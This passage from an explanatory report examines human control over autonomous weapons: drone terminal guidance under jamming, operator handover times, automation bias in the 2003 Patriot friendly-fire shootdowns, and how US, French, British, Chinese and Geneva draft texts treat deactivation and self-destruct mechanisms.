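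Drone makers have responded with terminal guidance, in which onboard software steers the last part of the flight. The operator marks a target on the screen while the video is still good. The software stores the target's appearance, finds the best match in each new camera frame, and steers towards it. If the link then fails, the drone continues towards the target the operator chose.

According to Just Security, earlier versions of the American Switchblade 600 could pursue a selected target after losing their data connection, although operators flew them for most of the mission and gave up control only in the final dive.

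If the drone loses sight of its target, tracking can turn into choosing a new one. Suppose the marked vehicle drives behind trees at 10 metres per second, in an area with ten similar vehicles per square kilometre scattered at random. After 2 seconds it could be anywhere within 20 metres of where it disappeared, and the chance of another such vehicle being inside that circle is about 1%. After 20 seconds the circle has a radius of 200 metres and a hundred times the area, and the chance is about 72%. A drone that picks up the first matching vehicle it finds has in effect selected a new target, though its makers may describe this as "reacquiring" the old one. Limiting how long the software may search, to a few seconds in this example, would prevent this.

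Operation Spiderweb, the Ukrainian attack on Russian airfields, falls between the two. Operators had chosen the groups of targets, but Just Security reports that each drone could still identify and prioritise targets with its own computer vision after losing signal. The software could therefore influence which aircraft a drone hit. Parked bombers don't scatter as tanks do, so the drones still found the group that the operators had approved.

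Russia's V2U, a loitering munition, would be a clear case of a weapon selecting new targets if the reports are right. Ukrainian intelligence described it as autonomous after Russia deployed it in February 2025. It can reportedly find, select and attack targets without an operator, including where jamming has cut off radio control. This description comes from Russia's enemy, though Ukraine has had the chance to examine wreckage. Wreckage is good evidence of the drone's processors and cameras, but much weaker evidence of whether Russian crews let it choose targets on a particular flight.

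### How much does onboard guidance help?

The most widely quoted figures come from *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025) by Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies. She reported that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that successfully engaged their targets from 10–20% to about 70–80%. At those rates, a unit would need an average of five to ten manually flown drones for each success, but fewer than 1.5 with autonomous navigation. Sofia and colleagues also associate AI-enabled navigation with substantial improvements in mission effectiveness, but they don't give a rate.

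An effect of that size is plausible, given where the jamming gap occurs, but the figures do not come from a controlled comparison. Units may have given the better drones to their better pilots or used them in better weather, and developers have reasons to remember successes more than failures. Counting only the flights in which the software achieved a lock would also produce a higher rate than counting every launch.

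The figures also provide little evidence about the controversial kind of autonomy, in which drones pick new targets themselves. They cover drones that navigate and home in without a steady radio link, mostly towards targets that people have picked, so they cannot show that letting drones choose would raise the hit rate further. The hit rate also doesn't measure whether drones hit the right targets, since a drone that drifts onto the wrong truck and destroys it may still be counted as a success.

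### Keeping a person connected by cable

Both sides have also avoided jamming with much simpler technology. A fibre-optic drone trails a hair-thin glass cable from a spool. Commands and video travel through the cable as light, so radio noise doesn't affect them. The operator keeps a clear picture until impact and can turn the drone away as late as its momentum allows. The drone also emits no radio signal that the enemy could use to locate it or its pilot.

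By 2025 both armies were using such drones in large numbers, typically with 10 to 20 kilometres of cable and sometimes much more. The spool takes up weight that could have gone to explosives or a larger battery. The cable can snag on trees or break in a sharp turn, and fibres left on the battlefield can lead the enemy back to the launch site. A drone loses its link if its cable breaks, so it still needs instructions for losing contact.

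Fibre-optic drones weaken the claim that jamming leaves armies no choice but autonomy. They let people supervise attacks within cable range, and soldiers have adopted them because they work, without any rule requiring it. But cable is no use for a drone that must fly 500 kilometres, and a swarm of fifty would need fifty cables and probably fifty pilots.

### Can an enemy defeat a weapon by jamming it?

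If a weapon stops when it loses its link, an enemy can easily defend against it by breaking the link, but if it continues, its operators cannot call it back. War on the Rocks published a related argument for autonomy, that autonomous weapons are becoming critical because American forces may have to fight in the Indo-Pacific without reliable communications. On this view, people exercise their judgement before launch, when they authorise the use of force.

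An armed robot that loses contact can stop, choose a target itself, or finish an attack its operator has already approved. For example, suppose 70 of 100 drones lose their links before impact, 50 of them after the operator has marked a target. If every drone stops on losing contact, 30 attacks go ahead, compared with 80 if drones may finish approved attacks. Only the remaining 20 attacks would require the drones to choose their own targets.

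Those numbers assume that operators can usually identify a target before the jamming starts. If the jammers reach further than the operators can see, perhaps only 10 of the 70 drones have a marked target when their links fail. Finishing approved attacks then yields 40, and letting the drones choose would add 60. The case for autonomy therefore depends heavily on how far from the target the jamming starts and how far away a person can recognise the target, both of which armies can measure. Relays, cables and better cameras all strengthen the case for human choice. Sofia and colleagues treat connections that survive jamming as an engineering problem, with pilot projects in 2026 and 2027 and validation under realistic military conditions by 2030. Much of the civilian technology they would build on has not yet been shown to work against an enemy who is trying to break it.

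Continuing the mission autonomously does not fully solve the problem of jamming either. An enemy who knows that a drone will choose its own targets once cut off can jam it and set out decoys. An operator with a working link might have recognised a plywood tank, or noticed that the drone's target was a tractor parked beside an armoured vehicle. A jammer also emits a strong radio signal, so the attacker can locate and destroy it, and drones that held fire and waited can then resume.

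The harm a mistake can do depends on where the robot is. A munition hunting warships far from shipping lanes endangers few civilians, so its commander may reasonably let it continue for a short, fixed time. Over a town, a weapon with the same permission could kill people whom an operator would have spared. Commanders can set the response by area, so that a drone that loses contact over open sea follows its last orders, while one that loses contact over the coast locks its weapon and turns back. This works only while the drone can determine its position, and a jammer that cuts its link may also prevent it from doing so.

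## Can a human take back control in time?

An operator with a working link to a robot may still be unable to take control of it in time. If the operator was watching another screen when the trouble started, they must first find out what is happening. The transfer of a task from the robot back to a person, which engineers call a handover, takes time even when all the equipment works.

### The five steps of a handover

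Suppose a ground robot in autonomous mode meets a vehicle that its software cannot classify. The handover starts with an alert, such as a tone at the operator's console. The operator then has to drop another task, turn their attention back to the robot and find the right screen.

Understanding the situation usually takes longer. Puscas (2022) divides this step into three levels in *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a study for the United Nations' disarmament research institute. The operator perceives the elements of the scene (a white van, a crowd, friendly soldiers), comprehends what they mean together (the van is collecting the wounded), and projects what will happen next (it will cross the robot's line of fire in twenty seconds).

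The operator then accepts control with a deliberate act, such as pressing a key. Airline pilots do this aloud, saying "you have control" and "I have control", so that neither wrongly believes the other is flying. The handover ends with the first correct action, which here is an order to hold fire. An operator can act quickly but wrongly, so the time until the first touch of the controls is a poor measure of success.

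When the operator initiates the handover, the first steps are usually complete because the operator has already noticed a problem. However, this kind of handover never starts if nobody notices the problem. When the robot initiates the handover, the operator may know nothing about the scene, and the situation is probably difficult because the software has just failed to handle it.

A handover can also be full or partial. In a partial one, the operator might take over the choice of targets while the robot keeps steering. This gives the operator less to do, but it helps only if they know exactly which tasks are now theirs. An operator who has taken over only the steering but believes they also control the weapon may be surprised when the robot fires.

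### How long drivers take

Researchers have measured handovers most thoroughly in cars that drive themselves until they reach a limit, such as missing lane markings, and then call on the driver to take over. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies, with 4,556 participants in total. Takeover time ran from the alarm, or the dangerous event if there was no alarm, until the driver intervened. The mean was 2.72 seconds, but the means for individual experimental conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest mean came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown.

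| Condition | Average change in takeover time |
|---|---|
| Using a handheld device | 1.33 seconds slower |
| Eyes closed beforehand, compared with staying alert | 1.19 seconds slower |
| Alarm by sound or vibration, compared with a visual alarm only | 1.41 seconds faster |
| Second takeover in the same experiment | 1.00 second faster |
| A long time to respond, compared with a short one | 1.35 seconds slower |

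The figures for closed eyes and for types of alarm each come from five or fewer studies. In the last row, drivers who had longer to respond used some of the extra time, which shows that takeover time is partly a choice.

Averages also hide the slow drivers, who are the most likely to crash. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) warns against designing for the mean, because a substantial share of drivers take much longer. In one experiment it reviews, older drivers who had been reading took an average of 4.33 seconds to take back control, with a standard deviation of 1.84 seconds. If their times followed a log-normal distribution, a common shape for reaction times, about 8% of such drivers would need more than 7 seconds, the time many experiments allow.

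Even a driver who reacts in time may not understand the situation. Researchers typically count a takeover as complete when the driver turns the wheel by more than 2 degrees or presses the brake by more than 10%. In another experiment in the review, Wu and colleagues gave drivers 3, 7, 11 or 15 seconds to take control. Drivers given 7 seconds or more took over after 3 to 3.5 seconds on average, but the researchers recommended allowing 15 seconds. Other recommendations in the review start at 5 seconds. However, drivers may dismiss a very early warning as a false alarm.

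Driving is only a proxy for operating a weapon. A driver sees the road directly and has practised braking for years, while a robot's operator sees the scene through a camera, perhaps with a delay, and has to identify objects that an enemy may have disguised. This suggests that weapon handovers take longer. However, a soldier whose only job is to watch may react faster than a driver who is reading a book. Liang and colleagues cite 1,143 takeovers in real cars, reported by four manufacturers, which took an average of only 1.14 seconds. The drivers were mostly test drivers paid to watch the road. Only five of the 129 studies used a real car. The simulator figures are probably best treated as a rough lower limit for handovers in which a person has to judge a target.

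### One operator and six robots

An operator may also be slow to respond because another robot needs help. Robotics researchers estimate how many robots one person can handle with a measure called fan-out:

fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time

Neglect time is how long a robot can work acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long the operator must then spend on it. If each robot can work alone for 50 seconds and then needs 10 seconds of attention, the fan-out, or number of robots one operator can handle, is (50 + 10) / 10 = 6.

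For an armed robot, neglect time is a planned temporary absence of supervision. Each of the six robots is unsupervised for 50 seconds of every minute. If each makes six attacks an hour, like the patrol robot described earlier, the group makes 36, and 30 of those would be expected to happen while the operator is busy with another robot. Fan-out therefore measures how many robots a person can keep working, which may be many more than that person can supervise. One remedy is to let each robot fire only while it has the operator's attention.

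The formula also assumes that the robots need help one at a time. If the neglect and interaction times vary at random around the same averages (exponentially distributed), a robot that needs help finds the operator busy about 71% of the time, and the average wait is 14 seconds. With three robots, the average wait falls to about 4 seconds. If jamming or a shared software fault makes all six robots need help at once, the last one waits 50 seconds. The operator can shorten the dangerous period by first ordering all six to hold fire and then dealing with them one at a time.

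In simulations, Cummings and Mitchell (2008, *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*) found that including the time drones spend waiting for an operator cut the predicted number of drones per operator by up to 67%, which would reduce six drones to two. The main cause was that operators lost track of the situation and did not notice that a drone needed them.

Experiments with people support this. In *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles* (Cummings and Guerlain, 2007), 42 US Navy personnel supervised 8, 12 or 16 simulated Tomahawk cruise missiles and redirected them to urgent targets. Their performance and situational awareness were significantly worse with 16 missiles. The study suggested that performance deteriorates once an operator is busy more than 70% of the time. By that standard, one operator could supervise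 at most four of the robots in the example, which together need 40 seconds of attention a minute, or 67% of the operator's time. But redirecting a missile is a fairly well-defined task, and a robot that meets an ambulance may need far more than 10 seconds of attention.

Messages meant to help can also distract. In *The Need for Command and Control Instant Message Adaptive Interfaces*, Cummings used a chat window to measure the awareness and workload of people supervising simulated Tomahawk missiles. Some concentrated on answering the messages and neglected the missiles.

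### Trusting the machine too much

An operator who responds in time may still approve whatever the software suggests because of automation bias, the unwarranted reliance on a machine's output. Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested this by asking 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile. Participants could change their answer after receiving advice from an AI system or a human analyst. People with the least experience of AI tended to distrust it slightly. Those who knew a little were the most prone to over-trust it, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most.

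This suggests that a short introductory course could leave soldiers more credulous than no course would. But the participants were members of the public with nothing at stake, so the study is weak evidence about trained crews in combat.

Evidence from real crews comes mostly from accidents. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Puscas attributes the misidentification partly to a badly designed display, which made the crew think the airliner was descending towards the ship, and partly to overconfidence in the ship's Aegis system. Nobody successfully challenged the identification. Accident investigations cannot isolate a single cause as experiments can, but they can show how people over-trust a system when lives are at stake.

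### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft and killed three airmen. Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, led the laboratory's study of the shootdowns and describes them in *Patriot Wars* (2017).

In automatic mode, Patriot fires unless an operator stops it. Engineers adapted this mode from Safeguard, a system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, among friendly aircraft, where mistakes are much more likely. The Army at first told crews not to use automatic mode, but came to rely on it after using it against Iraqi ballistic missiles in 1991.

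The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March 2003. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when its radar showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, heading straight for them. The battery sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. The crew fired in self-defence, as its rules allowed, and killed both men in the Tornado.

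The British inquiry found many contributing causes. The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault, probably in its power supply, and the aircraft's crew had no warning of it. The Patriot battery lacked the codes for a second, unencrypted identification system that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could reach headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery, and its crew could not see the wider air picture. The inquiry calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was working apart from its headquarters. The computer's criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles covered models from all over the world, and the Tornado's descent matched them.

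Sources disagree about how long the crew had. The inquiry says about one minute, while Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, says less than ten seconds. They may have started counting at different moments. If the longer figure is right, the crew had far more time than most drivers need to take over a car, but still lacked the information to use that time well. The inquiry concluded that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

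After this, commanders had batteries keep their launchers on standby, so that the system could stay in automatic mode without firing. On 2 April, interference between radars created a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. Hawley writes that the tactical director at battalion headquarters gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, readying a launcher was enough to make it fire. The interceptor found no ballistic missile where it was heading, but its seeker detected a US Navy F/A-18, and the interceptor destroyed the aircraft. The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, was returning to an aircraft carrier.

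Under the standby arrangement, people decided only when the launchers were ready, and the computer decided when to shoot. The tactical director either did not know this or forgot it under pressure.

Official findings put more of the blame on the soldiers. According to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, the military investigation found that two batteries had mistaken the jet for an Iraqi missile and that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures. An Army board also recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the engagement after launch. Hawley calls this hindsight and argues that the crews did what the Army had trained them to do. Both accounts could be true, since a crew can break a written procedure while following habits its training encouraged.

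### Nine missiles among 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot a substantial success against its intended targets. Its crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none caused damage or deaths. However, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same period, or more than 4,000 for every enemy missile.

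At that ratio, even a very accurate classifier produces a worrying share of false alarms. If it misclassified one friendly flight in 10,000 as a missile, it would raise about four false alarms alongside nine real ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would be wrong. Two of the eleven American Patriot engagements (18%) hit friendly aircraft. A crew that had seen the system classify thousands of aircraft correctly could still have had good reason to doubt the next alarm.

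The board concluded that a largely automatic protocol suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for this war, and it recommended more operator involvement and control. It also found that the identification system had performed very badly, as it had in many earlier exercises. Even with more control, operators would still have needed another way to recognise friendly aircraft.

The operators' skills had declined too. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes an Army briefing that attributed the decline to 12 years of training focused on ballistic missiles, during which some of the skills needed to keep track of other aircraft had "atrophied".

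### What changed afterwards

After the second shootdown, the US Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for units to get permission, so the order in effect took Patriot out of the war. Luckily, Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles. The Air Force still held this authority in 2017.

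The British inquiry's reviewer recommended that every aircraft test its identification equipment with a control authority after take-off, and that the Tornado's cockpit warn of every kind of failure in that equipment. These measures help because they do not depend on a missile crew noticing anything.

The Army added oversight to its firing decisions and taught crews how to question the computer's classification of a target. It also tested a new command post that would take firing decisions away from two people in a van. In that 2006 test, mistaken attacks on friendly aircraft and the conditions that lead to them were still "all-too-frequent", according to Hawley. The new software's demands on operators also exceeded the Army's training standard. In 2013, the Pentagon's operational testing office, DOT&E, assessed a later test and found that training was still inadequate for complex engagements.

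### People as a last resort

France's Defense Ethics Committee warns against treating people as a last resort, to take over whenever automated functions "don't know what to do". It argues that people who are responsible for a decision must be able to control it. It adds that people who get used to automation may refuse to take control, or lose confidence that they can handle a complex situation.

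Improving the software does not remove this problem and can make it worse. Puscas describes an "automation conundrum", in which people become less ready to take over as a system becomes more reliable. A general quoted by Hawley described a Patriot operator's day as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". If a robot needs an operator to take over once in 1,000 hours, someone who supervises it for 1,600 hours a year will get only one or two chances a year to practise.

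Better software can still be worthwhile, because having fewer emergencies may outweigh a worse response to each. For instance, if operators correctly handle 90% of ten emergencies a year, one goes wrong each year. If better software reduces emergencies to one a year, but operators then handle only half correctly, one goes wrong every two years. The danger is that designers will assume operators still succeed 90% of the time.

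The committee recommends training for everyone from operators to strategic leaders. Drivers took back control of cars faster the second time, which suggests that training helps in familiar situations. There is weaker evidence that it helps in the rare cases where a person is most needed. Hawley notes that extreme situations are hard to reproduce in simulators, and that Patriot crews repeated their old mistakes when tests departed from the script. Soldiers also moved to other posts before becoming truly proficient, a problem that longer postings might fix but drills cannot.

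Better interfaces help mostly at the start of a handover. Alarms that operators can hear or feel get their attention sooner than a light on a screen, but operators still have to work out what is happening. Puscas reports proposals to keep operators alert during quiet hours by having them search for particular objects or investigate anomalies, and by prompting them to check the system's status. One expert she interviewed doubted that any interface could make it easy to step back into a situation after a long lull. Others objected that a simple display may merely hide a system's complexity.

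Using the display to show modes clearly is more promising. A design standard from the FAA, the American aviation regulator, requires automated systems to alert users who select a potentially unsafe mode. A Patriot console built on the same principle could have displayed a warning that readying a launcher would fire it, and required confirmation. That might have saved the F/A-18, though a crew convinced that a missile was coming might have confirmed anyway.

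Designers can also make a late handover less dangerous by programming a robot that hunts for vehicles to hold fire until someone answers its alert. A crew facing many missiles at once cannot wait, and Hawley accepts that defending against such attacks requires a high level of automation, because operators who intervene too much could be overwhelmed. The better safeguard then is to restrict in advance what the weapon may shoot at, as with a ship's close-in gun. The British inquiry thought that Patriot's criteria should have reflected the known threat from Iraq. Narrower criteria might have kept the Tornado from being mistaken for a missile, without adding to the crew's work.

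## What do military rules and treaty drafts require?

Governments broadly agree that people must keep some control over an autonomous weapon, but they disagree about what that requires. Some think it can be enough to set limits beforehand, like the narrower target criteria that the British inquiry wanted for Patriot, while others think somebody must also be able to stop the weapon during its mission.

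The main American text is the Pentagon's 2023 directive. In France, the most detailed guidance is the Defense Ethics Committee's 2021 opinion, which advises the minister but does not bind the armed forces. Britain set out its position in a 2022 policy paper, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, and China set out its own in a working paper submitted the same year to the Group of Governmental Experts in Geneva, where states discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The group's own working draft is the *Rolling text* of 18 December 2025.

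| Text | Must a person be able to stop the weapon? | How quickly? | Must it be able to stop itself? | Must supervision be continuous? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US directive | Only if it is an "operator-supervised" weapon | Before damage becomes unacceptable | It must end an attack that exceeds its limits, or ask an operator | No |
| French committee | Yes when control requires it, by means that may vary | No set time | Only where commanders choose this safeguard | No |
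| British policy paper | Not in every case | No set time | Not specified | No |
| Chinese working paper | Yes, for "acceptable" weapons | At any time | Not specified | Human control must be constant, but the paper does not define it |
| Geneva draft | Not if it has a mechanism to stop itself | "In a timely manner" | Not if somebody can deactivate it | No |

### What the American directive asks for

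The Department of Defense requires every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon to have clear procedures for trained operators to "activate and deactivate system functions". The display must also show the system's status and make clear which actions the operator must perform and which the system will perform.

The clause refers to functions, so it could cover switching off target selection while the robot keeps flying. But it does not specify when the procedures must work. A submarine crew might be able to switch a torpedo's target search on and off until launch but have no way to communicate with it afterwards. On a plain reading, the torpedo would still meet the requirement.

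The "governable" principle is the closest thing to a general American requirement for an off switch. It is one of five ethical principles for military AI that the Secretary of Defense adopted in February 2020 and that the directive incorporates. It commits the Pentagon to building AI with the ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences and to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior".

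This commitment is limited in three ways. It applies only to AI capabilities, so it may not cover an old close-in gun that follows fixed rules. It does not specify who or what must deactivate the system, so an internal monitor might be enough. It also covers only unintended behaviour. If a robot attacks a column of tanks an hour after a ceasefire has begun, it is doing what its designers intended, and the principle does not clearly require that anybody be able to stop it.

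Under the directive, a weapon that cannot complete an engagement within its commander's limits on time and area must end the engagement or get further input from an operator. For weapons that need senior review, three officials must verify that the design does this before formal development begins. Before fielding, they must also verify that engineers can reprogram the weapon fast enough to correct unintended behaviour discovered after fielding. Because reprogramming happens after an error is discovered, it cannot protect people who were near the robot when the error first appeared.

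The directive does not require every autonomous weapon to have an override, but designers have a reason to include one, because only supervised weapons qualify for the defensive exemptions from senior review. An autonomous weapon without an override must go through the review, but officials may approve it.

Just Security notes that the American standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" does not require operators to be in constant control. In a 2016 statement, American diplomats at the United Nations said they had deliberately left the standard vague because the right level depends on where and how a force uses the weapon. This is reasonable for the Defense Department, whose weapons range from ship's guns to torpedoes. But it also makes the standard hard to violate, because the department judges what is appropriate for the weapons it builds.

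Just Security reads the directive as not currently authorising any offensive, fully autonomous weapon, and adds that the Pentagon has never directly said it is not deploying one. The directive supports only a cautious version of this reading, because it does not ban such weapons and sets out a procedure for approving them.

### Which version is in force?

As of March 2026, the directive had last been updated in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises the US Congress. The presidential order of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to issue a new update. In late July, Just Security still described the update as pending. As the deadline approached, *Trump's AI mandate*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, urged the Pentagon to build human control into the weapons themselves rather than only refine its definitions.

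The Pentagon does not seem to have announced a new version by early December 2026, which suggests but does not confirm that the 2023 text still applies. The order also called for a classified annex, so some of the new rules may never become public.

The order indicates what an update should contain. The White House wants all military AI to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to "take corrective action as needed". The phrase "as needed" fits two readings of this requirement. If it applied to each weapon throughout its mission, it would be much stricter than the 2023 directive, because nobody can monitor a drone that has no communications link. If it applied to a type of weapon over its years in service, reviewing the records after each mission and correcting the software would be enough.

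Under the order, agencies must ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company or adversary can disable an AI system without the government's knowledge and approval if American forces depend on it. The order followed a dispute in which, according to the Arms Control Association, the AI company Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons. The military reason for the rule is that a supplier with a remote switch could disarm a ship during a battle. The rule also means that only the government can decide to stop a weapon, even if the supplier is the first to notice a fault in the software.

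The Pentagon can reissue its own directive at any time, so some critics want firmer rules. *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, from the Center for American Progress, calls on Congress to include guardrails in the defence bill for fiscal year 2027.

### French guidelines and five ways to regain control

The French Defense Ethics Committee relies mainly on the chain of command in its guidelines for PALWS, the partially autonomous weapons that France is willing to use. Under guideline G6, commanders must define a framework for every mission, with a target, limits of space and time, constraints and rules of engagement. The weapon must never be able to leave this framework unless the chain of command intervenes. Under G5, only the chain of command may change the targets of a mission in progress or cancel it, and commanders must always evaluate the consequences of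 a weapon's lethal actions.

Under G7, if an urgent situation calls for a new framework, the chain of command must receive an alert and explicitly approve the change. G8 prohibits one PALWS from giving another a mission outside the original framework without prior approval.

If a robot has lost its communication link, nobody can approve a new framework for it, so it must stay within the existing one, as under the French doctrine on lost contact. It cannot expand its own authority, but the existing framework may still allow it to attack.

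On the more sensible reading of G5, a timer can end a mission, because commanders who set a one-hour limit have already decided to end the mission after an hour. Read strictly, G5 might also seem to prevent this, since a timer is not part of the chain of command.

G17 calls for mechanisms that keep the weapon under human control, "including emergency deactivation systems if necessary". The words "if necessary" leave room for a PALWS without an emergency switch. The committee considers a device that inhibits the weapon after an incident very important, but "merely one solution among all the possible organisational or technical safeguards". It wants designers to have solid grounds for choosing such a device and the procedures for using it.

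For cases in which a person has to take control, the committee gives five examples of suitable means.

| Means | What it contributes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Self-destruction if the link fails, adapted to the weapon's speed and surroundings | Ends the mission when nobody can intervene | Causes an explosion, perhaps after a false alarm |
| Constant communication between machine and command | Lets a person intervene at any moment | Fails under jamming and in deep water |
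| Geographical tracking | Shows where the robot is | Stops nothing by itself |
| A device that interrupts the manoeuvre or orders a return to base | Ends the attack and may save the robot | Needs a working link and enough time |
| An order confirmed by two different means | Makes false or mistaken orders less likely | Slows the order down |

The measures on the list serve different purposes. Self-destruction does not return control to anyone, and tracking helps mainly with finding the robot afterwards. The committee compares untracked weapons to the First World War shells that the armed forces still dig up. Double confirmation is a good safeguard for an order to attack, but it could cause harm by delaying an order to stop. In the dive described earlier, a second confirmation that took 2 seconds would have moved the point of no return 100 metres further from the ambulance.

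The committee gives constant communication only as an example, and it does not expect continuous supervision of every attack. It accepts that human control may consist of "supervising high-level goals" while the weapon handles the combat actions. Soldiers still need enough information to follow the mission, predict what the system is trying to do, and take over when necessary. Commanders decide how much control each weapon and situation requires. This kind of control would be little help to a sailor who has to judge one radar track in four seconds, but it could suit a ground robot that reports every few minutes.

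### Britain accepts limits set in advance

The British government's 2022 policy paper requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in any weapon that identifies, selects and attacks targets. People may supervise the weapon in real time or control it by setting its operational parameters beforehand. The paper treats a weapon with neither form of involvement as unacceptable.

Under the second form, Britain could field a munition that nobody can call back, provided its users had set suitable limits on where, when and what it attacks. The paper sets no maximum time without contact and no deadline for a stop command, leaving both to be judged for each weapon, much as the American directive does.

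Britain has also endorsed the non-binding Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023. The declaration asks states for safeguards against failures, such as disengaging or deactivating a system that behaves in unintended ways. Its wording closely follows the "governable" principle, and it also fails to cover a robot that works as intended in a situation that has changed.

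### China's wide middle ground

China's 2022 working paper divides autonomous weapons into acceptable and unacceptable ones. An acceptable weapon may be highly autonomous, but it must always remain under human control, and people must be able to suspend it at any time. On this point the paper is stricter than any of the Western texts. Taken literally, it would exclude a torpedo without a guidance wire, and a drone would become unacceptable once jamming cut its link.

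The unacceptable class is much narrower. It keeps the five characteristics from China's 2018 paper, including that nobody can terminate the weapon once it has started, that it kills indiscriminately, and that it can evolve by learning in ways that exceed human expectations. If a weapon must have all five to count as unacceptable, many weapons belong to neither class. For example, a munition with no radio and fixed software falls outside the acceptable class because people cannot suspend it whenever they choose, and outside the unacceptable class because it does not evolve.

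The paper does not settle what states may do with the weapons in between. As a diplomatic working paper submitted in Geneva, it is also weak evidence of what China requires of its own forces.

### What "and/or" allows

The Geneva draft applies to far more weapons than the French definition of a LAWS. It covers any weapon system that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks, even if a person has set the target's parameters beforehand. The draft allows for some types to be excluded later. As it stands, it would probably cover a loitering munition that searches for radars, although France would not call that weapon a LAWS.

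The Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) lists five measures to ensure human judgement and control. One is that states should ensure that LAWS "can be deactivated in a timely manner and/or incorporate" a self-destruct, self-deactivation or self-neutralisation mechanism. A weapon with either feature satisfies this clause.

| Weapon | Can a person deactivate it in time? | Does it have a mechanism of its own? | Does it satisfy the clause? |
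|---|---|---|---|
| Patrol robot with a stop command and no timer | Yes | No | Yes |
| Patrol robot with no radio that self-neutralises after two hours | No | Yes | Yes |
| Loitering munition with a stop command and a self-destruct timer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Drone with no radio and no timer | No | No | No |

The clause therefore allows a weapon that no person can recall. Suppose that both patrol robots work for two hours and attack every object that matches their target profile, and that six such objects appear per hour. Ten minutes into the patrol, the software in both robots starts to mistake tractors for armoured vehicles. If an operator notices and stops the first robot within a minute, it makes at most an expected 0.1 further attacks. The second robot, which cannot be recalled, continues for the remaining 110 minutes and makes an expected 11.

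The draft does not define "timely". For the diving munition, it could mean before impact, in which case an operator who has just noticed the ambulance needs 11 seconds. It could also mean soon enough to prevent a second attack. The word applies only to deactivation, and the clause sets no time limit for the self-destruct and other mechanisms, so it would allow a 15-day timer as well as a 15-minute one.

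The 1996 protocol on land mines is much more precise, setting deadlines for some mines and limiting how many may fail. The Geneva draft uses the protocol's names for the three mechanisms but not its definitions or numbers. Under the protocol's definitions, a software lock that could reopen might not count as self-deactivation, which requires a component to run out irreversibly.

If "and" replaced "and/or", a ship's close-in gun would need a self-destruct or similar mechanism even though a sailor can switch it off, and the ship could be lost if the gun neutralised itself during an attack. A torpedo in deep water would need a link that may be physically impossible. A more practical clause might require a stop command until launch or release in every case, and afterwards wherever a link is feasible. For periods without a link, it could require a mechanism with a maximum running time.

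Defenders of the existing wording can point out that the "and/or" affects only one of the draft's five measures. Under the other four, states should limit the types of targets, limit the duration, area and number of engagements of the operation, keep the weapon within a defined perimeter, and ensure that it cannot significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention. A weapon that nobody could recall would still have to meet all of these. The draft also says more broadly that "context-appropriate human judgement and control" is needed for compliance with international law. One could argue that this would require a working stop command over a busy town, even if the deactivation clause allows a weapon without one.

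That argument is fair, but it relies on weak wording. The draft introduces the five measures with "should", although it later adds that states must take them into account when they design, develop and use such weapons. A government could take the deactivation clause into account and still decide against it. It would also judge for itself what suited the context. For a robot with no radio, the most useful protection is probably the cap on engagements, since a cap of two would have prevented most of the 11 attacks on tractors.

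### Where the clause came from

The first half of the clause resembles the Red Cross's 2021 recommendations, which called for effective human supervision together with timely intervention and deactivation. The second half resembles a 2019 American working paper on applying the law of war to autonomous weapons, which listed self-destruct, self-deactivation and self-neutralisation mechanisms among the precautions a force might take. One of its examples was a torpedo that sinks if it misses, an idea that goes back to the Hague Convention of 1907.

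The draft joins the two clauses with "and/or", which looks like a compromise between states that want a person to be able to intervene and states that want to keep weapons that work without a communications link. This is a guess based on the clauses' resemblance to those positions, since the draft does not attribute its clauses to governments.

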